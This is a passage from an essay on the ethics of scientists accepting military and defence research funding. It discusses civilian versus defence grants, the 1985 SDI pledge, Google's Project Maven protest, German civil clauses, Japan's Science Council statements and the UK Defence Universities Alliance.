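|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a weapon | Yes, though others decide how to use it | Yes in general, but not each use | Usually |
| Applied work under a defence contract | Depends on the product | Usually, because the client sets the problem | Usually |
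| Basic research on a defence grant | Slightly, often through training and contacts | Sometimes, if the call or the field points to a use | To some degree, if the link is public |
| Open work without military money | As much as the same results would on a defence grant | Sometimes | No |

If critics object to defence grants for basic research because of what the military might do with a theorem, they have to also object to theorems that no army paid for. Their best arguments are therefore about endorsement and the training of people.

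### Why a civilian grant from the same government might differ

The Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation belong to the same government, and both spend taxpayers' money. One commenter on Leinster's post asked how a mathematician could refuse money from one and accept it from the other. In Master's discussion, John van de Wetering said the American government was putting children in cages at the border, and asked whether it would therefore be wrong to take any of its money.

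Grothendieck heard this argument so often that he named it the "transitivity argument". In his essay in the volume by Kaplansky and colleagues, he complained that people use it to accept one thing after another, each because it resembles the last, until there is nothing left to refuse. He wrote that researchers should refuse both kinds of money if civilian money really is as bad, and that those who find this too much to ask of themselves should admit it and refuse only the worse kind. This is a good reply to people who use the comparison as an excuse, but it assumes that military money is worse.

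One reason to think so is that an agency's mission affects what it pays for. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) reports that civilian agencies backed uses of AI suited to their own work, in health care, scientific research and space exploration. Arati Prabhakar, then head of DARPA, said in an interview in Worth's *Brainworks I* that her agency worked in "the national security world" and spent its $2.9 billion on everything from basic research to prototypes. She said the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health "own the job" of laying the foundation of basic research. Civilian money therefore shapes fields too, but usually towards non-military ends.

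However, the line between civilian and military agencies is not clean. The law that created the National Science Foundation in 1950 included national defence among its purposes. A mathematician's column, MAA's *How do you respond when you are asked to use your expertise*, traces the foundation to the scramble for new mathematics and technology early in the Cold War. In 2019 the foundation and DARPA ran a joint programme on machine learning hardware. A lobby group for American research universities also presents the foundation's work as a contribution to security. The Science Coalition's *Enhancing National Security and Protecting the Homeland* (2025) lists it beside the Defense Department among the agencies for which universities do "mission-critical research". (The coalition wants Congress to fund both, so it has a reason to stress this.)

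An agency's name can even be misleading. The Department of Energy is a civilian department, but its laboratories design American nuclear warheads, while the Defense Department has paid for breast cancer research since the early 1990s. A physicist who wants to avoid contributing to weapons should prefer a Defense Department grant for cancer imaging to an Energy Department grant for warhead physics. Whether researchers contribute to harm, and whether they could foresee it, depends on what the particular programme is for, who will get the results first and where its students are likely to go.

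The funder's name matters much more for endorsement, because that is what colleagues and students see. Someone who refuses military money to send a message has good reason to turn down even a military grant for cancer research and to accept an ordinary National Science Foundation grant, though both come from the same taxes.

Researchers also need to have civilian funding available before they can choose it. American social scientists around 1950 could hardly choose civilian money that the law did not allow. Rohde recommends two ways forward. One is to build lasting funding for research on international affairs that does not start from questions of security. The other is for scholars, funders and the public to keep openly discussing the drawbacks of defence money as well as its benefits.

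## Collective refusals and institutional bans

A physicist who turns down a defence grant on her own usually loses the money and changes little, because the funder can pick the next applicant. If most physicists refused, the funder might run out of good applicants. Scientists have therefore tried pledges, oaths and university bans, while some governments have begun to organise universities to take part in military research.

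### What a group can do that one person cannot

Suppose a weapons laboratory needs ten specialists and only 50 people have the right skills. If 40 of them refuse, the laboratory can still fill every post, but each further refusal leaves a post empty. Nobody therefore has much reason to go first. A public pledge helps because each person can see how many others have signed. The laboratory may respond by raising salaries or training newcomers, so a shortage matters most when the skills take years to learn.

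A group rule also changes what people expect. Students whose professors all refuse weapons work learn that doing such work needs a justification, and officials who expect refusals may plan without universities.

The rule can also protect those who refuse. If everyone else in a department takes defence grants, the one person who doesn't will bring in less money and support fewer students, which may hurt her chances of promotion. If the department bans the grants, her colleagues give up the same money. She still has to compete with researchers at other universities, which is a reason to apply the rule widely.

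A consequentialist can defend a flat ban if judging each project separately would produce worse outcomes. For example, a university might receive 100 proposals a year for defence-funded projects, of which 90 would each do one unit of good and ten would each do 30 units of harm. Suppose its ethics committee approves all the good ones but also four harmful ones, because applicants who need money describe their work favourably. The approved projects would do 90 units of good and 120 of harm, so a ban would avoid a net harm of 30 units.

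If the country is then invaded and the good projects become worth two units each, the committee's decisions do 180 units of good and still 120 of harm. A consequentialist would then have to drop the ban, but someone who thinks weapons research violates a constraint would still refuse to do it, whatever the totals.

Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules that would have the best results if people generally accepted them, might keep the ban somewhat longer, because a rule can't protect anyone if people abandon it whenever they are alarmed. But J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to obey a rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. A university could instead write the exception into the rule, for instance by letting two-thirds of its senate suspend the ban for two years at a time.

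### The pledge against Star Wars

In spring 1985 the office running the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's "Star Wars" programme, began recruiting university scientists. About 3,000 inquired, and officials presented this as enthusiasm. Physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois responded with a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. They argued in the pledge, which the American Physical Society reprints, that taking part would "give legitimacy to this program" when officials wanted prestigious institutions to help win support in Congress. *Discursive Choices*, a study of the boycott, describes SDI as a rapidly growing research programme rather than a working weapons system, so the scientists were refusing to do the research that mainly made up the programme.

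By the end of September 1985, 53 of the 73 physics faculty at Illinois had signed, Physics Today reported. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students across the country had signed by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. A newspaper report that October, quoted on the UC Berkeley CS Division's *Statement on Star Wars* (1985) page, said that nearly 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments had signed. Shulman's *Math Society Votes Down Funding by SDI, Military* reported that members of the American Mathematical Society later voted, with 57% in favour, to lend SDI no support.

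Signing could put a researcher's funding or job at risk. One professor in *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*, a news report from October 1985, said that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told the Senate in July that he did not much want to fund people who spoke out against the department's aims, "even for basic research". Many of the people with the most to offer SDI worked at government and industrial laboratories. Critics there wrote a letter to Congress instead of signing a pledge, because for some of them a pledge might have meant promising to resign.

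The United States never built the space shield, but it is hard to credit the pledge with that, because budget deficits, arms control and technical criticism all gave Congress reasons to spend less. SDI's budget grew from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to nearly $4 billion in 1989, though Congress gave it less than Reagan requested. The Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

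The pledge also did not clearly cause a shortage of researchers. In June 1986 Physics Today reported that SDI and the Pentagon were paying for a growing share of physics research. Simon Worden, an SDI official, said that very little of the programme's work was basic research and that he believed few engineers had signed the pledge. More plausibly, the pledge made it hard for officials to claim that scientists supported them.

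Physicists were also more divided than the signatures suggest. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposed SDI, paid for a poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They thought SDI was a step in the wrong direction by 54% to 29%, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77% to 21%. Many physicists therefore opposed the shield but not the kind of research the signers had promised to refuse. About 90 scientists joined a committee in support of SDI.

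Jack Ruina, an engineer who had once run the Pentagon agency now called DARPA, shared the critics' doubts about SDI but objected to their methods. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that academic life suffers when colleagues pressure each other over which cause is just. Siekevitz replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that politics had already shaped the funding, and that scientists should be free to tell others why they resist it. Siekevitz seems right that scientists should be free to persuade each other, but Ruina's worry is serious if someone who signed the pledge has to judge the promotion of a colleague who took the money.

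Some opponents at Cornell had wanted to ban all SDI research from the campus. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, believed they dropped the idea because political tests for research would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. The signers also worried about academic freedom, and in a longer version of the pledge, reprinted in *Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010), they warned that officials might classify any open project that succeeded.

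### Oaths

*Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* is about a Hippocratic oath for scientists, an idea that Rotblat also supported when he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Such an oath is hard to make precise. An engineer who designs air-defence missiles and one who refuses to could both sincerely swear to use science for the good of humanity. Since 2022 France has required new doctoral graduates to take an oath, but it is about scientific integrity, so a weapons designer could keep it.

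In 1957, 18 West German nuclear scientists, including Max Born and Otto Hahn, declared that none of them would help to make, test or use nuclear weapons. The pledge was specific enough that anyone could check whether they kept it. West Germany never built nuclear weapons, but the declaration explains little of that, because the country had already promised its allies in 1954 that it would not build them.

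### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to identify objects such as vehicles in drone footage. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to stop supplying software for the project and to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. A week later Google published principles promising not to develop AI for weapons, though it said it would continue other work with the military.

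The protest very probably caused Google to leave Maven, since its managers had hoped to win more defence work and reportedly complained about the damage from the backlash. But Palantir and other companies took over the work, which is consistent with the replaceability argument, and the armed forces went on to use the system widely. The employees had power over Google because it needed their skills, and that power did not extend to its competitors.

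In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, less than seven years after employees won it. Those employees had no vote on the removal. Two of Google's leaders wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. That December the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google's Gemini model on a new AI platform.

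### Civil clauses in Germany

A university can make a promise harder to drop by writing it into its constitution. Many German institutions have done this with civil clauses, which limit them to research for peaceful purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces the first clause to the Allied occupation. The Technical University of Berlin, whose predecessor had worked on the V-2 rocket, began teaching in 1946 under a ban on military research, and its senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. More than 70 German universities and research institutions now have a clause. Most adopted theirs after long discussions among staff and students, and Frankfurt's students voted on one.

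The clauses have not kept German scientists out of military research. Since the mid-1950s the defence ministry has paid for it at places such as the Fraunhofer Society, a large organisation for applied research. A clause therefore affects where the work happens and who can avoid it more than whether anyone does it.

Altmann and colleagues consider the separation of military and civilian research valuable in itself, partly because it helps scientists from countries hostile to each other work together. Under CERN's founding convention, the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The physicist John Ellis recalls visiting a possible partner with CERN's director-general. The meeting ended early after their hosts said they worked on military lasers. Ellis believes this strictness helped CERN host teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States.

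That is plausible, since a government will pay more readily for a shared laboratory if the results will not go into a rival's weapons. But a civil clause does not guarantee cooperation once a war starts. CERN chose not to renew its agreements with Russian and Belarusian institutes when they expired in 2024, a decision Altmann and colleagues regret. Particle physicists also give up little by working openly, much less than a drone laboratory would, because armies have few uses for their results.

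In June 2024 the directors of DESY, an accelerator laboratory in Hamburg, asked whether it should still exclude military research, and opponents there started a petition. Alexander Glazov, who works at DESY, fears that secrecy would drive away foreign partners and that the laboratory could become a military target in the middle of a city. He also says that many physicists joined because DESY was civilian, and would have to leave or work against their beliefs if it took on military research. If Germany needs more military research, Glazov would rather see it done in separate, well-protected facilities, which people who support rearmament could also accept.

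FONAS, a German association of disarmament researchers, gives another reason to keep the clauses. It warns that without them, each scientist would have to make the ethical decision alone while grants and career rewards moved towards military work.

Governments have been moving the other way since before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2014 North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to commit to peaceful aims, but it dropped the requirement in 2019. In July 2024 Bavaria passed a law that bars civil clauses and pushes universities to cooperate with the army. Opponents challenged it in the state's constitutional court in 2025. The same year, Germany's new federal government promised to remove obstacles to cooperation between civilian and military researchers.

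### Japan's three statements

The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949 to represent the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that it would never take part in research for war, and issued a similar statement in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry began to fund university research directly for the first time, seeking research it could apply to military equipment. After a long debate, the council reaffirmed both statements in 2017. It criticised the amount of government intervention in the new programme and called for more money for civilian research.

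Universities sent the programme 58 applications in 2015, 23 in 2016, 22 in 2017 and 12 in 2018. Most of the fall came before the 2017 statement. The public debate may have discouraged applicants in 2016, and so may the low success rate in the first year. The statement probably helped to keep the numbers down afterwards, because it asked universities to review such applications and several decided not to allow them.

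The effect did not last. In 2022 the council's president wrote that it was no longer realistic to separate dual-use research neatly from other research, and in 2025 universities sent more than 100 applications. By then the government was more worried about China and North Korea, and many universities were short of money. Relations between the council and the government had also worsened. In 2020 the prime minister refused to appoint six of the council's nominees, and under a law passed in 2025 it stopped being a state body in October 2026. Many Japanese scholars suspect that the government was punishing the council for its statements, but these events do not prove it.

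### A manifesto without a pledge

About 50 physicists, including Carlo Rovelli, published a manifesto in January 2026 as Quantum Scientists for Disarmament (2026). They oppose military funding of research and reject the use of their own work for weapons or surveillance. Quantum sensors, for example, could guide drones, and quantum clocks could help armed forces navigate. They also want a public database of every public university project funded by a military or defence agency.

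Unlike the SDI pledge, the manifesto does not commit its signers to refuse anything. They say they do not mean to target individuals, they welcome colleagues with military grants, and they acknowledge that many researchers have few other sources of money. This is fair to junior scientists and should make the manifesto easier to sign. But funders lose no applicants because of the manifesto, so its influence has to come from persuasion.

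Some of its claims are too strong. The signers write that weapons "have never been built not to be used", yet the nuclear powers have built and dismantled tens of thousands of warheads without firing them in war. They are more convincing when they point out that a democratic government may hand its military research on to an authoritarian one. Their database would be useful even to people who disagree with them, since nobody can measure what a refusal achieves without knowing who takes the money.

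### The UK Defence Universities Alliance

The British government has organised a public commitment by universities to support defence research. The Defence Universities Alliance, announced on 13 July 2026, has 35 founding members, including Oxford, Edinburgh and University College London (UCL). The ministry had planned for up to 20 members but received almost 100 applications, according to the Henry Royce Institute's *Boost for skills and research as 35 universities across the UK partner* (2026).

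The Ministry of Defence's *Apply to become a founding member of the Defence Universities Alliance* says that Britain is entering "a new era of threat" and has to innovate at a wartime pace. It calls for a "whole of society" approach that includes schools and banks as well as universities. Competition with China was part of the idea from early on. Wonkhe's *The Defence Universities Alliance opens for business* cites an earlier newspaper report that compared the plan with seven Chinese universities closely linked to the army and said Labour wanted to match the innovation of "systemic competitors".

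The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) commits members to "actively growing" research that supports defence aims. Members also agree to publicise their defence work and its importance, to include defence careers in impartial careers advice, and to let arms companies and the armed forces attend careers events. In return, the ministry offers them contact with officials and industry, and a chance to influence its research plans.

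Membership brings no funding for now, but the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says members may later get exclusive or favoured access to some. A university can leave at any time without penalty, but leaving would be harder once it depended on that money. The ministry also hopes to "reorientate academia towards Defence and National Security", which goes well beyond helping researchers who already want to do this work.

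Critics object to that ambition. The campaign group Demilitarise Education warns in *Defence Universities Alliance* that members will move research away from social and environmental problems and lend their prestige to the arms industry. *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that union branches at Cardiff and Swansea passed motions against membership. Swansea has also dropped a pledge not to market arms industry jobs to its students, according to *Swansea University used to promise not to push arms industry jobs* (Peters, 2026). The university could hardly have kept both that pledge and the charter's commitments on careers, but this does not prove that it dropped the pledge to join the alliance.

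Meghan Udale is more sympathetic in *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, an article for the British defence think tank RUSI. Udale thinks closer cooperation could strengthen Britain's defences, but worries that large arms companies will end up with publicly funded ideas and graduates, and asks for clear governance and open ethical review.

UCL's provost, Michael Spence, defended joining the Defence Universities Alliance on grounds of academic freedom. *UCL joins Defence Universities Alliance despite backlash* (Musgrove, 2026) quotes him as saying that researchers who want to work on security should have the same opportunities as those in other fields. The vice-provost's office told people in the students' union that membership would not override ethical review of individual projects. Durham University, another founding member, says its staff are free to decline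 defence work and to criticise it publicly.

### Academic freedom and defence against attack

Article 5 of Germany's constitution protects freedom of research. A joint committee of the country's main research funder and its national academy has warned that some civil clauses may violate it, depending on their wording and legal status. A rule that forbids a professor to accept an army grant clearly restricts research, while a general commitment to peace restricts it very little.

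Altmann and colleagues reply that researchers are not truly free if lack of money forces them into military work. That is a loss of freedom, but the direct remedy is more civilian funding, since a ban alone removes one of their sources of money.

A university could respect both researchers who want to do defence work and those who object to it by neither banning such work nor promoting it. A strict civil clause fails that standard, as do a charter that commits a university to expand defence research and a law that pushes universities to work with the army. Bavaria's law protects professors who want army grants but overrides colleagues who voted to keep their own university's research civilian.

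The other main objection is that bans weaken the countries most likely to tolerate them. A German civil clause does not bind Chinese or Russian universities. If German engineers refuse to work on drone defences while Russian engineers improve the drones, the clause helps the attacker. This argument is strong when a country is short of people with the right skills, as Ukraine might be, and weaker when companies and specialised institutes can do the work, as they mostly can in Germany. But in that case the clause also prevents little harm, so its defenders cannot claim both that it does not weaken the country's defence and that it slows the arms race.

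A compromise that allows only defensive research can loosen over time. Flanders barred government funding for military research at civilian institutions from the 1990s until 2018, when it began to allow such research if it did not support offensive weapons, and it has since relaxed the rules further. Quantum Scientists for Disarmament expect such rules to loosen because a university that comes to rely on defence money in an emergency will find it hard to give up afterwards. Their warning is a reason to give any exception an end date, but a country under attack may still need the exception.
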